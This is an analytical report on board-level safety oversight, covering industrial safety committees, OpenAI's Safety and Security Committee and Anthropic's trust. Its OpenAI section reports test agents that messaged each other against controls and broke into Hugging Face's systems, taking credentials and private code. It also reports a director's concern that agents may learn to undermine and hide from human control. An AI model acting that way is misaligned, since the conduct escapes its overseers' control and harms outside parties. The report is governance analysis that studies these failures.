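Under-reporting is another possible explanation. Employers keep their own injury records, and a chief executive whose pay depends on the injury rate has a reason to want fewer injuries recorded. But violations also fell, and managers cannot leave those out because government inspectors find them. This makes under-reporting less likely to be the full explanation.

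### A study with the opposite result

*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper presented at an accounting conference in January 2022, reached the opposite conclusion. It treated the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that tightened corporate governance after accounting scandals, as an outside cause of changes to boards. Injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards. These companies also became less likely to tie executives' pay to workplace safety, whereas Guo and Wang found that companies became more likely to do so.

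Both results are plausible in theory. Outside directors may stop managers from cutting safety spending to make this year's profits look better. But they may also know little about the business beyond its financial results and so press for higher earnings, which could lead managers to make those cuts.

It is odd, though, that the two studies disagree, because the law and the stock exchange rules were part of the same wave of reform and affected many of the same companies. There are several possible reasons:

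- They may define a change of board differently. A company that moved to an independent board in 2001, expecting reform, could count as forced to change in one study and as already compliant in the other.
- They may cover different companies or years. Guo and Wang found that the benefits were concentrated at companies with long-term, employee-friendly investors, so a sample with fewer of these could show no benefit or even harm.
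- They may treat sites differently. An average across sites gives most weight to companies with many sites, while an average across companies counts each board once.

The studies also conflict over pay contracts, so differences in how the researchers measured injuries cannot explain the whole disagreement. This suggests that it comes at least partly from which companies they chose or how they defined a change.

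Guo and Wang's study deserves more weight because they describe their sample, the size of the effects and how the effects varied between companies, whereas the conference paper's abstract gives only the direction of each result. But the two teams studied the same reforms and disagree on whether injuries went up or down. Until someone explains the disagreement, the 9 per cent figure is a reasonable estimate from one study, not an established effect.

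The conference paper also found fewer injuries where executives' pay depended on safety performance, and more where their bonuses depended heavily on other results. Share-based pay was linked to fewer injuries where executives' wealth rose with the share price, but to more where they gained from bigger swings in the price. These are associations, and companies that already care about safety may be more likely to write it into contracts. Still, the findings suggest that the whole pay package matters, not only whether it includes a safety component.

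### Diversity and power

Kaitlin Wowak, Yoonseock Son and Corinne Post studied 266 companies from 2002 to 2011 (1,442 yearly observations) and found fewer workplace accidents and injuries at companies with more women on the board. According to Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, the association was stronger when the women held powerful positions on key committees. Wowak attributes this to women in those positions feeling more comfortable speaking up and being more likely to get results.

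The finding about committees is more relevant here because an expert without a vote, like BP's refinery adviser, may face the same difficulty. But companies choose their directors, and a company that gives women important committee posts may be better managed in other ways that also reduce injuries.

Laws that force companies to change their boards offer a stronger test. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a review by the research institute RAND Europe, cites Haidar's study of board gender quotas, which used data from 48 countries. The quotas' effect on workplace safety depended on a country's legal system and on whether unions were present.

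The review also links powerful chief executives to better safety outcomes, and overconfident leaders to more accidents. The first finding is hard to reconcile with Massey, where Don Blankenship had about as much power as a chief executive can have. Power presumably makes it easier for chief executives to do what they already wanted, whether that is paying for better ventilation or ignoring the inspectors. If most powerful chief executives care about safety, their average safety record will be good, but that won't help a board whose chief executive doesn't care.

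Court rulings can provide comparisons too. In *Gantler*, in January 2009, Delaware's Supreme Court held that executives owe a company the same duties as its directors do. The ruling increased the legal risk for executives of companies incorporated in Delaware but not for those elsewhere. Comparing injuries at the two groups of companies before and after the ruling can therefore test whether executives' personal liability affects safety, though not whether a better board does.

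### Safety committees and expert directors

Most studies of board committees look at ones with a broader remit than safety. SafeWork NSW's *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders phase 1 report* used several years of data on companies in the ASX 200, an index of large Australian firms. Companies whose boards had a subcommittee for corporate social responsibility showed more commitment to workplace safety and had better safety outcomes. So did companies that took safety into account in executives' pay. A corporate social responsibility subcommittee may spend much of its time on charity or carbon emissions, so having one could simply be a sign that the company worries about its reputation.

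Burke and colleagues, in a study that Ebbevi and colleagues cite, found that board committees with specific goals achieved better results than general sustainability committees. This gives some support to narrower committees and fits with SEEAC's experience at BP, where four directors had to cover everything from refineries to pandemics. But the study was about companies' social performance in general, not accidents.

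The closest thing to a direct test is a 2016 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, in which J. H. Murphy examined whether board health and safety committees improve health and safety. Murphy could not find conclusive evidence that they did, although 90 per cent of the committees' members were convinced that they strongly improved it.

The members may be right, since an inconclusive study can miss a real effect. But their confidence is weak evidence, because people seldom think a committee they serve on is useless.

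Murphy also found no evidence that the members had formal education in health and safety, and argued that companies would never accept a lack of relevant education on a financial committee. The thesis therefore provides little evidence about the kind of committee California now requires, whose members must have relevant safety experience.

Murphy found that 25 to 40 per cent of listed companies in a selection of high-income countries had a board safety committee. In the survey that PG&E's directors saw, fewer than 7 per cent of S&P 500 companies had one. These figures are probably based on different definitions, but there are enough such committees to study.

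There is even less research on directors with safety expertise. Only 8 of the 49 works that Ebbevi and colleagues reviewed dealt with directors' competence, fewer than for any other topic in their framework. Their best comparison comes from hospitals, where Veronesi and colleagues found in 2013 that health professionals on the board had a positive influence on performance. The suggested reasons are that they understand the organisation better and have more credibility when they seek support for new policies. This gives some support to the CSB's view that BP needed a refinery expert on its board. The comparison is limited, though, because doctors on a hospital board deal with everyday problems, while a process safety expert is there mainly for accidents that may never happen.

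These studies measure injuries, hospital performance and general ratings of companies, but not the spills, fires and chemical releases that a process safety expert would mainly be trying to prevent.

### What the reviews concluded

Ebbevi and colleagues set out to learn what distinguishes the boards of companies with healthy employees from other boards. None of the works they found addressed that question, so they looked for gaps in the research instead, and reported a "total lack of research on the basic mechanics" of how boards influence health and safety.

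Of the 49 works in their review, 28 contained empirical data, 16 only made recommendations, and 5 made recommendations that went far beyond their data. The researchers organised the material using a framework from HSE's 2006 report on best practice, and found no convincing evidence for that report's recommendations either. Their search ended in May 2017, so the review leaves out some more recent statistical work.

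HSE ran into the same difficulty when Britain's nuclear regulator asked it whether good corporate governance contributes to safety. HSE's *Exploring the relationships between corporate governance and safety* (2023) found little previous work and no easy way to identify companies with good safety performance. The researchers instead examined ten disasters and major failures, including the Boeing crashes and a 2011 explosion at the Pembroke refinery in Wales that killed four people. Recurring boardroom problems included dismissing bad news and lacking competence in the company's risks. The report concluded that poor governance probably contributes to many major accidents, but that it is "not yet clear" that good governance leads to good safety.

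RAND Europe's review is the most recent and the largest. The researchers screened 1,061 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and kept 80, which they sorted by design:

| Design | Studies |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials or statistical syntheses of several studies | 1 |
| Systematic or other high-quality reviews | 6 |
| Large studies covering several sites, or comparative studies | 36 |
| Small studies, often at a single site | 27 |
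| Descriptive or self-reported accounts | 10 |

The reviewers concluded that senior managers play a significant role in safety. Activities such as setting objectives, visiting sites and monitoring indicators were consistently associated with better outcomes. But most of the studies were correlational, and few tried to establish causes. Lloyd's Register Foundation describes over half of the studies as robust. This refers to their design, because the reviewers did not fully assess how well each study was carried out. Most of the research concerns executives, so it is better evidence about chief executives than about part-time directors.

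The single randomised trial, by Schwatka and colleagues, avoids the problem of companies choosing for themselves. It tested a leadership programme for small-business owners and senior leaders. Companies' formal safety policies improved, but a year later their employees did not report better safety leadership or a better safety climate. The researchers thought a year might have been too short. Even so, formal policies are much easier to change than what employees experience, and measuring only policies would have made the programme look successful.

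The three reviews addressed different questions but reached much the same conclusion, that boards probably matter for safety but nobody has measured how much. The reviews are not fully independent, since RAND Europe's includes the one by Ebbevi and colleagues.

### Which companies appoint safety directors

Simply comparing accidents at companies with and without a safety director could overstate or understate the director's effect, because companies do not make these appointments at random.

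Dangerous companies have more reason to appoint a board safety committee. These committees are more common in mining and oil, so a comparison across all industries could make them look harmful even if they help. Courts and shareholders also impose them on companies with bad safety records, as happened at Massey under a settlement.

HSE's 2003 survey found that board-level direction of health and safety was more common at the top-performing companies. Well-run companies may appoint safety directors because they take safety seriously in general. They may also have had fewer accidents anyway because of newer equipment or better managers, which would make the directors look more useful than they are.

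Timing is also a problem, because many companies make changes after an unusually bad year, and the years that follow tend to be more normal. A refinery that averages 10 serious leaks a year might have 16 in one year by bad luck. If its owner then appoints a safety director, the number will probably fall back towards 10 even if the director has no effect on safety.

Researchers can adjust for industry, size and past accidents, but managers' attitudes are much harder to measure. The 2003 listing rules helped with this problem because companies did not choose when to change. California's law also forced companies to act, but it left no comparison group. A regulator could learn more by introducing a requirement for different companies in different years, ideally in random order.

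HSE's sample of ten disasters has the reverse problem, because it includes only companies that had one. If all ten boards dismissed bad news, that would be weak evidence that doing so contributes to disasters unless we knew how many boards at safe companies do the same. The researchers warned that the same faults probably exist at companies that have had neither an accident nor the scrutiny that follows one.

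### Injuries and disasters

Injury rates had been improving before both the Texas City explosion and the Deepwater Horizon blowout, so even a perfect study of injuries would not settle whether independent boards prevent disasters. Guo and Wang's result is therefore evidence that independent boards may reduce falls, cuts and other common injuries. It would apply to explosions only if the extra spending also paid for things like relief valves and gas monitors.

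Counting disasters is hardly a practical way to test whether board safety committees work. If 100 hazardous companies each had a 1 per cent chance of a major accident every year, and half of them created committees that halved their risk, one would expect 5 accidents over ten years at the companies without committees and 2.5 at those with them. But there is about a 23 per cent chance that the companies with committees would have at least as many accidents as the others, so a researcher could easily conclude that a very effective reform had failed.

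The researcher would need nearly 70 accidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual statistical threshold. These 100 companies would take about 90 years to have that many.

A more practical approach is to study events that are closely related to disasters but common enough to count, such as well kicks, pipe leaks, or overdue inspections. With a few hundred leaks a year to study instead of one accident a decade, a researcher could see within a few years whether a new committee made a difference. But companies would have to collect these figures in the same way and publish them for each site, and many now publish little beyond injury rates.

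## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more formal power than any of the industrial safety committees. Boeing's committee can question managers and recommend changes, but the SSC can stop OpenAI from releasing a product. Its chair specializes in AI safety, and a second specialist joined in September 2026. The SSC belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, not to the company's own board.

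In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into another company's computers. The committee had gained the power to delay releases almost two years earlier. It is still unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs.

### From advice to delaying releases

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and later built a business that the nonprofit controlled. Its board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, after several safety researchers had left. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that one of them, Jan Leike, had accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products".

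At first the SSC looked more like a management working group than a board committee. OpenAI (2024) named nine members: four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior staff, including the heads of security and safety systems. Counting Altman, employees outnumbered outside directors six to three. The committee's first task was to evaluate the company's own safeguards over 90 days, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

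Two more outside directors joined that summer: Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. In September, about three weeks after the review was due to end, Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair. The other members were Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Morris reports that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations of new models and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

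BP and Boeing had kept executives off their safety committees from the start, so OpenAI only caught up with them when it removed Altman from its own. OpenAI's committee could also delay a launch, which went beyond the powers of the other two. An equivalent industrial committee would have been able to keep a refinery shut or hold back a new aircraft.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

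OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have objected. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control a new operating company.

The operating company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Its purpose, or "mission", is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The foundation kept about 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors.

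Both attorneys general dropped their objections in October 2025 in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest version of the list, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What the agreement leaves open |
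|---|---|---|
| Place | The SSC is a committee of the foundation's board | Only the chair has to stay off the company's board |
| Duty | On safety and security, directors consider the mission and not shareholders' financial interests | What counts as a safety or security issue |
| Power | The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release; a separate contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | The wording of the contract |
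| Information | The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get on safety | What happens when managers have not told the company's board |
| Resources | The company provides staff and technology that the foundation reasonably needs, and the foundation's board has the last word in a disagreement | Whether the SSC gets staff of its own |
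| Outside oversight | The attorney general gets advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority | Any regular contact with the SSC; the twice-yearly meetings are with a different foundation committee |

The committee can halt a release even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow it. The company writes that policy, so a committee that could act only after a model crossed a threshold would depend on management to set the thresholds correctly.

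The rules on information are weaker than they look. Kolter can sit in on every board meeting and read every board paper, but BP's board papers left out the figures its directors needed. The agreement does give the foundation access to the company's employees, so the SSC could ask engineers directly. A board resolution of September 2024 sets out the SSC's authority in more detail and may include stronger rights to information, but OpenAI has not published it.

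The agreement also doesn't require safety expertise or reporting of the committee's recommendations. California's law on electric utilities requires both, and the utilities have to report the recommendations to the state every quarter. OpenAI has to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, but the agreement doesn't require that report to cover the SSC.

### How independent the committee is

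The committee belongs to the foundation's board, which separates it from the company in law but much less in practice. In September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and campaigners that had opposed the restructuring. The foundation can remove the company's directors, but nearly all of its own directors would be voting on their own seats.

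Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. The training may help, but it is hard to check whether a director who knows the company's revenue targets has ignored them when considering a release. CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would protect the foundation's independence and got no reply.

Not For Private Gain found commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among six of the ten directors. Only one of the committee's four members, D'Angelo, was among the six, a smaller share than on the full board. His company, Quora, runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. That could count as a material tie, but the agreement lets the company's board decide which of its own directors are independent.

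OpenAI had also promised that, within a year of the restructuring, the foundation would have a second director who was not on the company's board. It appears to have kept that promise in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano.

### Kolter and Christiano

OpenAI's committee has two members whose careers have centred on the hazard it oversees. The CSB asked BP to appoint one expert director, and it is unclear whether BP ever did.

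Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He studies how to make AI models robust, meaning they keep working properly when someone tries to fool them. In 2023 his team showed that an automated method could bypass the safeguards of large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. When OpenAI appointed him, he was also chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up (OpenAI, 2024).

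From 2017 to 2021, Christiano ran OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He helped develop a standard method for training models on human feedback and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He sits on the foundation's board and the SSC, but is only a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, his public view of the AI industry was probably gloomier than most new safety directors' views of their industries. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He called these figures subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He doubted that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable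 level.

Christiano's first main reason for concern was that AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research, with each generation quickly building a better one. His second was that companies train agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could teach them to undermine human control and hide that they are doing so. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the danger significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised its safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment is not evidence that OpenAI has become safer.

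He also still works for the US government as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents the more obvious conflict of interest, in which a director of one company tests its products, or its competitors', for the government. But it also means the government can no longer use one of its leading experts for that work.

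The recusal applies to his government job, not to his work on the SSC. The foundation's one-sentence description doesn't cover what he should do if the committee considers something his other employer has an interest in, such as OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

### The releases it delayed

In November 2025 Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. He told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had taken certain precautions.

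He was more forthcoming when he testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more data before its final review had also caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back.

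No comparable evidence exists for the safety committees at BP and Boeing. Kolter had a reason to present the committee as effective, but he testified under oath about specific events that could be checked against OpenAI's records.

The coalition's account of the testimony omits the models involved, the dates, the length of the delays and the committee's reasons. Kolter's description would fit either a two-day delay to finish some paperwork or a two-month delay that led OpenAI to rebuild a safeguard. Managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that caused them little inconvenience.

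### The break-in at Hugging Face

Over a weekend in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, and the tests were supposed to stay inside the company. The agents took internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only about a week later, after Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to the police.

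The technical failures are a matter for engineers, but the weeks before the attack matter for judging the board. Not For Private Gain drew a sequence of decisions from OpenAI's reports and the press:

- In May, an OpenAI team noticed agents that should have been working separately exchanging messages. It did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required".
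- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
- On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

The messages in May resemble a kick in an oil well. Nobody outside the company had been harmed, but agents were doing something that OpenAI's controls should have prevented. A safety committee that regularly received a list of such events might have asked why the tests were continuing, though it could not have intervened during the attack itself.

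There is no public evidence of whether the SSC received these warnings or approved the tests. It may have known nothing, since a team that doesn't recognise a warning is unlikely to report it to the board. That explanation is less convincing after 27 June, when staff had connected the activity to a test and chose to let it run. If they told the committee, its members would have to explain why they accepted that choice. The committee had expertise in hacking, since Nakasone had commanded the US military's cyber operations.

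The delays Kolter described all concerned model releases, whereas these agents were running in tests inside the company. The tests were still within the committee's remit, which covers the development of models as well as their release. Too little of the SSC's work is public to say that it neglected these tests as BP's committee neglected drilling, but a committee that sees its main job as approving launches could easily pay too little attention to what happens before them.

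### The committee's part in the response

More is public about the committee's role after the attack. OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The security firm DoControl, summarising OpenAI's statement, adds that OpenAI tightened controls on its infrastructure, which slowed research somewhat, and regularly briefed the committee on the controls and their effects.

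These briefings sound useful, particularly if the committee heard how much the controls were slowing research, because managers are most tempted to relax controls when they slow the work. But the committee was overseeing a review of events in which its own performance could fairly be questioned. OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to check what the models had done and did not ask them to examine what the directors had known.

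OpenAI also slowed some of its work in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused some training for two weeks and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI also paused much of its research on Astra, a new model with strong hacking abilities, until it could meet a tougher security standard.

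OpenAI announced the pause as the company's own decision, and it is unknown whether the SSC demanded it, approved it or only heard about it. The committee would deserve much credit if it ordered the pause, because a pause like this is expensive.

The same is true of Astra's release in early September. The committee presumably approved it, since *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the committee has the final say on such releases (Сизов, 2026). Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents by then.

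The decision was difficult. OpenAI had classed Astra's hacking ability as "critical", the top level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework contained no safeguards for models at that level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it. OpenAI promised an update in August, but Not For Private Gain found that it had not made one by the time it announced Astra's classification. OpenAI did describe precautions for Astra, including isolated testing and extra monitoring. The committee could have insisted on written standards first. Its reasons for not doing so, if it considered the question, would reveal more about its judgment than the two earlier delays do.

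### The people the committee depends on

The SSC's members are part-time, so they depend on others to examine the models. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he and four others signed Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that the committee had any staff. The foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking.

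Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the operating company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not really see the foundation as an overseer. That interpretation may read too much into Taylor's testimony, because he was answering a question about research staff, but it is consistent with where the foundation has hired people.

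Within OpenAI, a Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this and says the team still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports both accounts, which partly overlap. Senior staff in existing teams now have separate responsibility for risks such as biological weapons and hacking, and OpenAI says the people leading this work all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

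Whether someone still combines the separate assessments matters more to the committee than whether the team survived. Jain could do that, but directors would have good reason to ask how the new arrangement works. No public evidence shows that the SSC approved the change or was consulted about it.

### A letter from three dismissed researchers

In October 2026 the committee received a warning that did not come through management. A week after OpenAI dismissed them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on safety, wrote to the SSC and two advisory groups in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni also worked on. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

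They gave only their side of the dispute, but the accusations they answered suggest what it was about:

- They denied leaking information about new model designs to a news site, and said the leak had damaged their own work.
- Korbak and Balesni said their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs, at a time when OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation.
- Wang said she had opened an executive's sensitive email by accident, because the IT department had not removed access she no longer needed, and had reported it within minutes.

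Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. A company has a right to protect confidential information, and staff who help an outside investigator can still break its rules. But Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members and top executives, and thought senior people supported it. The SSC could check that claim by asking a few colleagues.

The researchers' larger concern was that the remaining staff would be afraid to raise problems. They asked OpenAI to honour Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also wanted clear rules for working with outside groups and no further loss of "monitorability", meaning how well people can follow a model's reasoning from the working it writes out before answering.

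These requests are within the committee's remit over safety practices. The first two also matter to the committee because outside evaluators and frank employees are its best sources of information that managers have not selected. Boeing's ombudsperson can go directly to Boeing's safety committee, but OpenAI's agreement with California does not provide for such a channel. The three researchers wrote to the SSC after they had lost their jobs. It is not publicly known whether the SSC replied, investigated the dismissals or had any say in them beforehand.

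### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had signed the 2025 agreement, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in early September 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His office also subpoenaed OpenAI, as reported in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley began a separate inquiry and wrote to Altman for details, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

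Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that it knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety, and that this makes it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

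OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The first point has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. But it is a better defense against the charge of unusual carelessness than against that of misleading the public.

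Bonta blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety and said the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI may have discovered many of these incidents only when it reviewed its records after July. If it knew about a good share of them earlier, the SSC should have seen a list, since it oversees safety practices. Either possibility would reflect badly on the reporting system.

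Boone and The Straits Times describe the case without mentioning the committee, and the claims they report concern the company's conduct. Bonta does not appear to be arguing that OpenAI broke the 2025 agreement, although disputes under it would go to the same San Francisco court. One possible reason is that OpenAI could keep nearly every promise it made about the committee and still have unsafe tests. The agreement gives the committee authority and gives its chair access to information, but it doesn't require the committee to find or stop anything in particular.

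After earlier disasters, lawsuits or settlements often led to new safety committees. OpenAI already has a safety committee with strong powers and expert members, so adding another would achieve little. The case could be more useful for the evidence it produces. Lawsuits made Boeing's board papers public, and if this one gets far enough, the committee's minutes could also become public and show when its members first heard about the agents' messages and what they did next.

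## Safety oversight on the boards of Anthropic and other AI developers

OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a model. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a group of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses most of the company's directors, and those directors oversee the managers who decide what to release. The trust can therefore change who supervises the company, but it usually has no say over a particular model.

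### A shareholder with no financial stake

Anthropic, like OpenAI's operating company, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

Public benefit corporation status mostly permits directors to consider more than shareholders' financial interests, and nothing in it makes them answer to the public. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Directors of an ordinary company who thought Musk was the wrong owner would still have had to accept a very high offer, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other factors.

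Anthropic made this point in 2023 when it explained why it had created the trust. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have good reason to put shareholders first, even though an AI disaster could harm people who have never dealt with the company. Anthropic wanted the trust to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect it to intervene in everyday decisions. For example, the trust was meant to make sure that leaders had reason to test models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

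The trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value. This share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published on the day the shares began trading, reported that this majority is four of the seven directors.

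The trust gained this power in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, rising to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

The trust's majority lasted only until May, when one of its four directors resigned. The seat was still empty in late October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The company's charter before the share sale let the chief executive break a tied vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so for about five months the trust's directors would have lost any vote in which the two groups disagreed. The delay suggests that replacing directors is too slow a way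 to deal with a dangerous release, though the trust may have been looking for exactly the right person.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold another special share, Class F, through a company they own together. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of public shareholders. The share lapses once the founders' company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

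Public investors therefore can't replace the board, whether they want faster launches or higher profits or think the company is being reckless. At Pike River, the chief executive resigned within weeks of a major shareholder losing confidence in him. An Anthropic investor who lost confidence in the chief executive would have to persuade the founders or the trust to act.

The trust's power is also limited. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, says that one of the trust's four directors is "designated". The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice of that director, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the matter to a vote of employees. The employees vote through another special class of shares, which the founders don't hold.

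The trust has four of the board's seven seats, so losing even one would end its majority. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules would normally keep an executive off that committee, but they exempt companies that someone controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is one of these companies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's control therefore allows an executive to help challenge the trust.

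Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That seems right for the designated seat, but they would do so only in a serious dispute, and employees might well side with the trust if it was about safety.

There may be a second way to bypass the trustees. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details. In early October 2026 loops found no such provision in the company's charter and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public. If the founders' share counts towards the supermajority, the founders would start with more than half the votes,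 and outside investors could not overrule the trust without them.

### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's board and trust have a part in safety decisions under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the July 2026 version, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on developing or releasing models. They approve a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months, and then send it to the board and the trust.

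| Decision | Who makes it | The trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing four directors | The trust | Can lose a dispute over one seat to a vote of employees |
| Choosing the other three | In practice, the founders | None |
| Developing or releasing a model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Learns of the decision afterwards, with the board |
| Going ahead mainly because competitors' models pose similar risks | The same two people, with the approval of the board and the trust | Can refuse |
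| Getting an outside review of a risk report | The company | Can demand one and must approve the reviewers |
| Changing the policy | The board | Gives advice |

The fourth row shows the trust's only clear veto over the company's work. It applies when a major part of the case for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies' models create anyway. A veto makes sense here because any developer in a race can make that argument, and managers under commercial pressure will find it attractive. But the veto depends on someone deciding that the argument played a major role, and the policy gives judgment calls about its own interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

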